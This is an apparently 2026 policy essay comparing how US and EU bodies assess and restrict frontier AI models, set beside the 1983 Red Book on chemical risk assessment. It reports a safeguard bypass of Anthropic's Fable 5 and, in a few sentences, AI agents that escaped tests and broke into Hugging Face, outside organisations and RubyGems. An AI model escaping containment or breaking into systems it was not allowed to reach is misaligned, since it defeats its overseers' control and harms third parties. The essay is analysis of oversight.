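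According to Budd's letter, the Treasury Secretary is to work with the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The three also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. The order therefore moved the assessment of hacking ability to security agencies.

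A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The account named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials cited national security concerns that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

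Those grounds justify some secrecy, since criminals could use even a ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to try. But the centre could have published its conclusions and said what it had left out, as METR did in November. Under a general halt, the public learns neither the conclusions nor what was left out.

The halt may also have been about which part of government controls this work. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cited reports that officials wanted the traditional security agencies to be in charge of national-security work on AI.

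The centre published at least one more report, on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it probably came out well over a month after the reported halt. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the instruction for a time. In August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

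The GLM-5.2 report is also more balanced than the DeepSeek release. It rates the model's security as "mixed" and notes that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It puts the model's overall abilities on par with those of an American model released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities on par with those of one released about four months earlier. The British institute, testing the same model, put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months. Outsiders could tell that the two government laboratories had separately reached similar answers only because both had published.

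An appendix to the report gives results for American models, which the centre had tested for comparison, with their developers' outer safeguards switched off. One benchmark measures how far a model gets in building working attacks on V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available points, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The government released this measurement of Mythos's hacking ability in a report about a Chinese competitor, although Mythos was one of the models whose dangers had reportedly prompted the halt.

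### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day the Journal's story appeared. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that the safeguards on Fable 5 could fail. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). By Friday morning, 12 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief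 of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials were meeting about the issue. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

When that failed, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement under export law, ten days after the President had signed an order disclaiming any power to license AI models.

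The legal basis was uncertain. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) noted that when a foreign user sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether this counts as an export. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

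The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Relations were already bad, and in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models.

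Anthropic said the danger was slight. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said that the American government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration attack.

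If that is right, the technique added very little to what an attacker could already do, and withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented few attacks. Anthropic ran the test itself, but some independent opinion supported the company. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal's technology policy reporter, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS NewsHour that many security experts who had seen the report considered the government's response an overreaction. Officials could reply that one bypass makes others more likely, and Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The two sides also disagreed about how much of that risk was acceptable, and they had no published standard to settle the question.

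The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new automatic filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. The word "approve" is odd because the American system has no preclearance.

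### What part the centre played

No published account mentions the centre's assessment as a factor in the decision to restrict the models. The officials Cai and Haslett named came from the Treasury and the White House, and the evidence came from Amazon. Ramkumar told PBS that national security and cybersecurity experts in the government had become alarmed, but he did not say where they worked, and some may have been at the centre. Lutnick signed the letter and the centre is in his department, so he could at least have asked its testers for their view.

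The centre's role in ending the restriction is clearer. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a reason to take a product off the market. They might still have supported the restriction, since a strong safeguard can have a flaw and officials may reasonably refuse to wait while a company fixes it. But the public has heard the testers' view only from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. A short published statement from the centre would have been far better evidence.

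Rasser argued that the government had taken one company's word over another's because it had no trusted process for checking a claim like Amazon's and choosing a proportionate response. The government had testers who knew the subject and an agreement that let them examine Anthropic's models, but no rule required anyone to consult them.

The White House soon intervened again, asking OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported in June. Officials can make such a request without publishing any finding, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days has a strong reason to agree.

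### A testing framework that only participants can read

The June order also called for a framework for voluntary testing. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but did not release the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Officials briefed invited companies the next day. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

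The framework was expected to set out how the government and a developer determine whether a model is covered, and the terms on which officials get early access, including confidentiality, security, intellectual property and protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA. The case for keeping the rest secret is weaker, since rules about who may see a model and for how long would not help an attacker much.

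Secrecy also weakens a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported that companies outside the briefing may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Fable 5 episode gives that description some support. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

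### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn, officials at the centre received a request to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials anonymously told the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

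Recent events make the critics' worry plausible. The centre had lost two directors in a few months and could not publish most of its findings, so a scientist who came under pressure would have had few people to protect them and no public record to point to. Because the reporting line is informal, officials' requests may not be written down. Officials could push for harsh findings as easily as lenient ones, depending on whether they like the company, and the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months.

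*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House group, without statutory authority, that Trump set up in October to lead on AI. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had earlier called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" on social media. The former officials did not say that the centre's staff would report to this group, but anyone judging a finding about Anthropic would want to know whether the staff did.

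Those who favour closer ties can also cite June, when senior officials made a decision within a day on the basis of a telephone call from a company. A centre with a direct line to them could have explained how the safeguards had performed in earlier tests. The centre is too small to demand attention in any other way. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But an informal request does not increase its $10 million budget, and nobody has to consult the centre just because its staff send reports.

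An organisation can advise the government privately and still publish its findings. Jade Leung advises the British government's AI Taskforce while serving as vice-chair of an institute that continues to publish. The American centre gained a private channel to officials after losing most of its ability to publish. Officials may now be better informed than they were in June, but outsiders are less likely to notice if a decision goes against what the testers found.

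### What the proposed laws would change

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The department that now houses the centre would therefore handle both assessment and decision-making. The proposals differ in when the government would step in and how much it would know by then, as the Fable 5 case helps show.

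Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Under it, Fable 5 could not have gone on sale until the government had examined it, so officials would have had an assessment to compare with Amazon's report when Amazon called. But every launch would have to wait for a decision. The government would also be vouching for each model it approved, which the British institute's founders wanted to avoid.

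The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to what Anthropic now gives METR. Government evaluators already working at Anthropic could probably have tried Amazon's technique within hours and told officials whether weaker models could do the same thing. But they might come to share the outlook of the engineers they work beside. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

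Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could still block a dangerous model, but it would have to decide case by case how weak a safeguard must be to justify that. Officials faced that problem in June. British MPs wanted their government to define acceptable risk for the same reason.

Rasser proposes a review agency created by statute, with new legal authority for emergency remedies designed for AI. It would have adequate funding, safeguards against capture (control by the industry it oversees), and a route to mutual recognition with allied countries. An emergency remedy could presumably be narrower than a worldwide shutdown, such as an order to repair one filter within a few days. The agency would apply the same process to every developer. Rasser answers the objection that companies or politicians would capture such an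 agency by arguing that the present system is more exposed, because a private company's unchecked claim can already determine what the government does. Anthropic has asked for something similar, and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

A power to block models does not by itself protect the assessor's right to speak. Under any of the three bills, the new regulator would sit in the same department as the centre, and officials could silence it in the same way unless the law required it to publish its findings. For cars, America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already both sets safety standards and publishes its crash-test data, so anyone who thinks a standard is too weak can check it against the results.

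## A European office that both assesses and enforces

The European Union already has the kind of body that the three American bills would create. Its AI Office evaluates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and enforces the AI Act of 2024, which governs them. The Act's rules for these models have applied to companies since August 2025, but the Office could only ask companies to co-operate until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

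The Office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. *Article 88* of the Act (Springlex's online copy) gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the Office. Under a definition that appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, every mention of the AI Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The Office's officials gather the evidence and prepare the decisions, and the Commission, led by 27 political appointees, takes legal responsibility for them and explains them to the public.

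### From a request for documents to a fine

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes powers that escalate in steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to provide technical documentation, summaries of its training data and reports on its models. If this information is not enough, or if outside experts warn of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

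The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how far that access can go. It can cover the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the computers that run it and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps the tests secret. Unlike METR, which has to accept Anthropic's terms, the Commission sets its own terms for access.

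The Commission may hire outside experts to run the evaluation. It must check whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI company or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company under evaluation can object in writing to the choice of expert.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. Officials may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action.

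Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion and €15 million for one with sales of €100 million. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file.

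The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety and the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act. The American government had no such power in June, and used export law to get Fable 5 withdrawn.

Neither the Act nor the Commission's rules set a number for acceptable risk, whereas the French and American nuclear regulators do. Most large AI companies have signed a code of practice that offers one way of complying with the Act. Under its safety chapter, the companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Office judges whether those criteria are good enough. The same officials can therefore decide both how dangerous a model is and how much risk is acceptable.

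### Sixty outside experts

The Act partly separates assessment from enforcement by giving the Office a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, may not work for an AI company, and do not seek or take instructions. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is a member.

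The panel advises the Office on how to test models and which ones to classify as posing a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The panel can't restrict a model or fine anyone. Its strongest power is to send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the Union or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

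*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel (31 of 60) must approve it. Companies, national governments and members of the public cannot issue one. The Office then has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it must close the alert.

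In the Act's introductory notes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces, the drafters describe alerts as triggering follow-ups "such as investigations". However, the binding rules leave the choice to the Office. The Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert.

Outsiders might not learn that an alert existed. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential business information and matters affecting the Union's strategic interests. But the regulation doesn't say whether an alert counts as an opinion. Panel members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so a scientist whose alert the Office had closed could not freely describe the evidence to a journalist.

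The Commission has a good deal of influence over the panel. It selects the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, pays for the tasks it requests from the panel and supplies the secretariat jointly with its own research centre. The members' right to begin an alert without permission therefore matters, because officials who do not want a warning cannot stop them from drafting one.

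### An invented alert

In this invented case, a company called Corvane sells a model in Europe. In early November three panel members read a paper by university researchers who got the model to shut down the pumps in a simulated waterworks. Real waterworks use the same control software, so the three start preparing an alert.

The three members want to see Corvane's own safety tests. Only a rapporteur, a member officially appointed to lead a task, can request them, so one of the three must first be appointed. The request needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and 23 support it. The Office takes two weeks to agree that the request is justified. The Commission then writes to Corvane, which sends its results in mid-December. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them, so the other 57 members must base their votes largely on the published paper and the judgement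 of these three colleagues. On 4 January, 34 members vote for the alert.

The Office receives the alert on 5 January and has until 19 January to decide. On 14 January it asks for the university's raw data, which arrives on 18 January. The alert counts as complete only then, so the deadline moves to 1 February. The Office could now close the alert, but it informs the board of member states and opens an evaluation, for which the Commission appoints two outside experts.

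They find that the model shuts down the pumps in nine of twenty attempts with its safeguards off, and in one of twenty with them on. The officials must then decide whether one in twenty is tolerable, with no published figure to compare it with. In the dialogue that follows, Corvane offers to block questions about this software unless the customer proves they work for a water company. The Commission makes the promise binding and ends the matter in March. If Corvane had offered nothing, the Commission could have required a fix or had the model withdrawn.

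By then four months have passed since the three members read the paper. The model has been on sale throughout, because the Commission did not use its emergency power. The panel's rules do not require anyone to warn the waterworks in the meantime.

### The first four months

Enforcement began just after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations during testing. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that Commission officials were already talking to both companies.

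The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, had found the Office "very cooperative" before August and wrote that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. More than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

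Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a harder tone on 11 September, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had admitted the incidents, so the criticism was reasonable. But the Office was still gathering evidence about AI companies' security, and a company fined later could argue that the Commission had made up its mind before finishing the assessment.

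The incidents exposed a legal question that the Commission has not settled, because the Office's strongest remedies concern a model's availability on the market and the agents that escaped were still being tested. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says that the Act is product legislation and that applying its powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Commission replied that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. That position supports a fine for careless testing, but it doesn't explain how a recall could help when nobody has bought the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested a more practical remedy, restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

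Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, adds that the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin and said they dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. According to Soares, the first formal requests covered the same subjects, so the requests she disclosed may have been part of the August round.

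The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. On its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, the European Commission mentions the meeting but no alert. By early December, no formal evaluation, restriction or fine had become public. As far as the public record showed, the Office had used only its mildest powers.

A shortage of staff may be one reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said that the whole Office had more than 140 staff and its safety unit had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. Britain's institute, which has no enforcement duties, has about a hundred technical experts. Christoph cites a report by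 the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave the Office more to supervise. It postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, but left the Office's powers over general-purpose models in place. According to Christoph's description of the draft under negotiation, the Office would become the only supervisor of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Its staff would then have to deal with ordinary consumer products, such as chatbots, as well as the risk of a catastrophe.

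### How medicines differ

The Commission also decides which new medicines companies may sell across the Union, but a separate agency assesses them. At the European Medicines Agency, a committee of experts from national regulators studies the company's evidence for up to 210 days, not counting time the company spends answering questions. It then publishes an opinion on whether to approve the medicine. The Commission consults the member states and takes the legal decision, normally within 67 days. If the Commission wants to depart from the opinion, it must explain why in detail.

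The European Commission has authorised well over a thousand medicines since the system began in 1995, nearly always in line with the European Medicines Agency's advice. The best-known exception is Orphacol, a treatment for a rare liver disorder. The agency's committee recommended it in December 2010, but the Commission refused it in May 2012 on legal grounds, arguing that the company had used the wrong legal route to support its application. An EU court annulled the refusal in July 2013, and the Commission authorised the drug that September, as the agency had recommended.

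When the Commission has doubts, it more often sends the question back to the agency. In January 2025 it asked the agency to look at new safety information on Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause bleeding in the brain. The agency stood by its favourable opinion, and the Commission approved the drug in April. With Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, the Commission asked the agency to reconsider its advice against renewing the authorisation. The agency repeated its advice, and the Commission followed it.

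The agency estimates a drug's risks and also judges whether its benefits outweigh its harms. That judgement depends partly on values, for example in deciding how many cases of brain bleeding are acceptable in return for a modest slowing of dementia. The European Food Safety Authority, by contrast, normally only estimates risk. Although the agency and the Commission are separate organisations, much of the decision on a medicine is already made in the agency's assessment, so there is some truth to the view that the Commission's decision is a formality.

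The separation still has a practical effect. Because the agency publishes its opinion, the Commission cannot quietly approve a drug that the experts rejected, and a company can use the opinion against the Commission in court. The AI Office does not have to publish an opinion before the Commission acts or decides not to act. If its evaluators thought a model too dangerous and their superiors disagreed, the public might see only that the model stayed on sale.

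### Promoting AI while policing it

The Commission wants Europe to build more AI as well as safer AI. Fortune (2026) described the enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy combining regulation with economic ambition, with billions of euros in fines on large technology companies and record investment in AI infrastructure within a week. The Office has also invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres. An official could be tempted to go easy on a European company that the Commission has supported, or to be harsh with its American competitors. Even if neither happens, an American company that loses a case can suggest that the Office was biased.

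The Commission could move the Office's enforcement staff away from the officials who promote AI without creating a new agency. It did something similar with medicines. Its pharmaceutical unit belonged to the department for enterprise and industry until 2010, when it moved to the health department. Jean-Claude Juncker planned to move it back when he became Commission president in 2014, but dropped the plan within weeks after health groups and members of the European Parliament protested.

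The Commission has publicly answered doubts about its resolve by pointing to its powers. Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and in September a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission's rules for the panel require experts to be independent of AI companies and to publish their interests. The Commission can therefore act and get independent advice, but it is unclear whether commissioners would restrict a model that European businesses depended on. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Commission had to give the Office "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately".

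### Disclosure to a body that can fine

The British worry that companies will tell less to an official who can fine them applies to the Office too. The evidence so far is mixed. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. But OpenAI was also the first company to offer the Commission direct access to its newest model, Regnier said in Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic had met officials several times without making such an offer. It offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has no power to fine AI companies. That is consistent with the worry, but Anthropic was giving Mythos to organisations that defend software, which made the agency a more natural choice than the Office.

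The Commission has responded by rewarding co-operation. Virkkunen said some developers received no formal request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Companies that do not sign the code of practice, such as Meta, can expect more questions and less trust than those that do. The rules protect business secrets, and a company that offers good commitments can avoid a formal finding against it. These arrangements give companies a reason to talk, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Office spared a company because its answers were good or because it was on friendly terms with the Office.

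Legal powers are most useful when a company has stopped co-operating, because the Commission can demand its test results and punish a false answer. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises the analyst Farrell's comparison of how Britain and the EU handled Mythos. The British institute published thorough tests within six days but depended on the company's goodwill, while the EU had a legal basis for oversight. Farrell recommended combining British technical expertise with European powers, partly by strengthening the scientific panel.

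## The 1983 Red Book and American chemical regulation

Forty years before the European Union set up its AI Office, American regulators of toxic chemicals also both assessed risks and decided how to respond. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and three other federal agencies estimated how dangerous a substance was and then chose whether to restrict it. Manufacturers complained that the agencies bent their estimates to fit their decisions, and wanted an independent panel of scientists to make the estimates. Congress ordered a study of that idea from the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. Regulators call the resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the Red Book.

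### Why Congress ordered a study

In the 1970s Congress passed many laws on environmental and workplace hazards. At the same time, new tests identified more suspect chemicals, and new instruments could detect them in tiny amounts. Direct evidence from humans remained rare. By the National Research Council's count, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, while some 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animals. Scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances.

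One of the disputes was about the sweetener saccharin, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban in 1977 because rats on very high doses had developed bladder tumours. The Delaney clause, a 1958 provision of food law, forbids any additive that causes cancer in animals or people, however little of it people eat. Because the FDA was following the wording of this clause, the proposed ban made saccharin look more dangerous than the evidence suggested. Congress passed a special law to keep saccharin on sale.

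The agencies disagreed about formaldehyde, a chemical in some home insulation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the insulation in 1982, while other agencies held off on restricting formaldehyde in their own fields. Manufacturers also challenged the government's decisions about asbestos, despite clear evidence that it harmed people.

Critics of the agencies said that officials overstated a substance's risk when they wanted to regulate it and understated the risk when they did not. They also blamed agency lawyers, who expected a court challenge and wanted every argument that might help.

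The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a "science court" in 1975, in which scientists would act as judges, hear experts from both sides and rule on the evidence without recommending a policy. The FDA tried something similar with the sweetener aspartame. A board of three independent scientists concluded that the FDA should not approve it. The process took more than a year, partly because the parties argued about who should sit on the board. The FDA's commissioner rejected the board's scientific reasoning and said the board had also misread the legal test for approval.

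In 1979 the American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, proposed a panel of 15 part-time scientists. Agencies could depart from the panel's findings only if they rebutted them. A bill from Representative William Wampler, H.R. 638, would have had 15 full-time scientists settle disputed questions within 90 days and required the agencies to accept their answers.

The committee that studied these plans had 14 members, including one from the chemical company American Cyanamid and one from the car workers' union.

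### What the committee recommended

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

- **Hazard identification:** whether the chemical causes a particular harm at all.
- **Dose-response assessment:** how the chance of harm changes with the dose.
- **Exposure assessment:** how much of the chemical people take in, with or without regulation.
- **Risk characterisation:** how large the resulting risk is, and how uncertain the estimate is.

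In the opening example of the AI tester, the result from the practice network covers roughly the first two steps, and the number of real attackers belongs to the third.

The committee's main recommendation was that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. An agency should write out its assessment before it decides, state which assumptions the assessors chose and why, and get outside scientists to review the document. The reviewers should see the assessment before the agency announces its plans, because officials have usually made up their minds by the time of the announcement. The reviewers should also be able to review decisions not to act. The agency could reject their advice but would have to show that it had considered it.

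The committee declined to recommend moving the assessors into a separate organisation. It thought the basic problem was a lack of data, which no reorganisation would fix. Assessors and regulators also need to talk to each other, since regulators may misread an estimate they had no part in producing. The committee saw delays and mismatched priorities where the two already worked in different organisations, as when one federal institute studied workplace hazards and another agency set the limits.

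The Red Book's most important objection to giving risk assessment to an independent panel was that assessment itself involves policy choices. Separation would only move those choices to the panel's scientists, who would then need to become politically accountable.

The committee admitted that it had little data to support this refusal and no accepted standard for comparing agencies, and that it relied heavily on its members' experience. It found no arrangement that clearly produced better assessments. That is a good reason not to reorganise four agencies at great expense, but it doesn't show that separation is useless. The committee accepted that separation might help keep policy pressure out of an assessment.

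The Red Book advocated "conceptual distinction, not separation" between risk assessment and risk management, according to D. Warner North, a member of its committee. Speaking at a workshop reported in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he added that practice had arguably gone too far in keeping assessors and managers apart. Later summaries often say that the Red Book recommended separating science from policy, which readers can easily mistake for a call for separate bodies. European food law later gave assessment and management to separate organisations.

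### Choices where the data run out

When the evidence is incomplete, assessors can continue only by choosing among several scientifically plausible assumptions, which the committee called inference options. Its objection to an independent panel depends on these choices. The committee listed 25 points in hazard identification where assessors may have to choose, and 13 more in dose-response assessment. For example, they may have to decide whether one positive animal study is enough or two are needed, whether benign tumours count as much as malignant ones, and whether the estimate should be the most likely value or a cautious upper limit.

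Suppose 10% of laboratory animals develop tumours at a daily dose of 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight, and people receive 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, ten thousand times less. No practical experiment can measure the effect of such a small dose, so the assessor has to extrapolate.

One option is to draw a straight line from the animal result down to zero:

risk = 10% × (0.01 ÷ 100) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

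If a million people took in this dose throughout their lives, about ten of them would develop cancer because of it.

The assessor can instead assume that the chemical does no harm below a certain dose. The assessor then takes the highest dose at which the animals showed no effect, say 10 milligrams, and divides it by a safety factor of 100. By convention, this allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, and another ten for differences among people. The limit is 0.1 milligrams, and people receive a tenth of that, so the exposure is within the limit.

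Both calculations use the same experiment. If the government wants to keep the risk below 1 in a million, the straight line gives a limit of 0.001 milligrams, a hundred times stricter than the safety-factor limit. The actual exposure is ten times the straight-line limit but a tenth of the safety-factor limit.

The experiment probably cannot settle which approach is right. If the straight line is correct, 1% of animals should develop tumours at 10 milligrams, but there is a 60% chance that none will in a group of 50. The "no-effect" dose may have had an effect too small for the test to detect.

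The committee cited three mathematical models that assessors had used to estimate how much of a nitrosamine, a chemical that causes cancer, would give the disease to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold range. The method chosen to convert animal doses into human ones can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35. Other choices usually matter much less. If five of 50 animals have tumours and a pathologist counts one more borderline growth, the rate rises only from 10% to 12%.

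Scientists and officials may disagree about which choices are scientific. In 1980 an outside panel reviewed the EPA's assessments of six air pollutants, and its members criticised the agency for relying on mouse liver tumours and a single model for low doses. The panel regarded these as scientific questions, but EPA staff thought that the science could not answer them and that the agency had settled them in its guidelines by choosing the cautious option. The panel never wrote a report, which added to the confusion.

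The National Research Council recommended that all the agencies adopt common guidelines that set the usual inference option in advance, with exceptions where the evidence on a particular chemical justified them. An official who assumes for every chemical that risk rises in a straight line with dose cannot be choosing that assumption to help or hurt one manufacturer, but somebody still has to decide how cautious the guidelines should be.

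### Whether a scientific finding can be free of values

Philosophers had been arguing about whether science can be separated from value judgements since Richard Rudner published "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" in 1953. Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist needs more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, deciding that a chemical is harmless involves a value judgement even if the scientist never thinks about policy.

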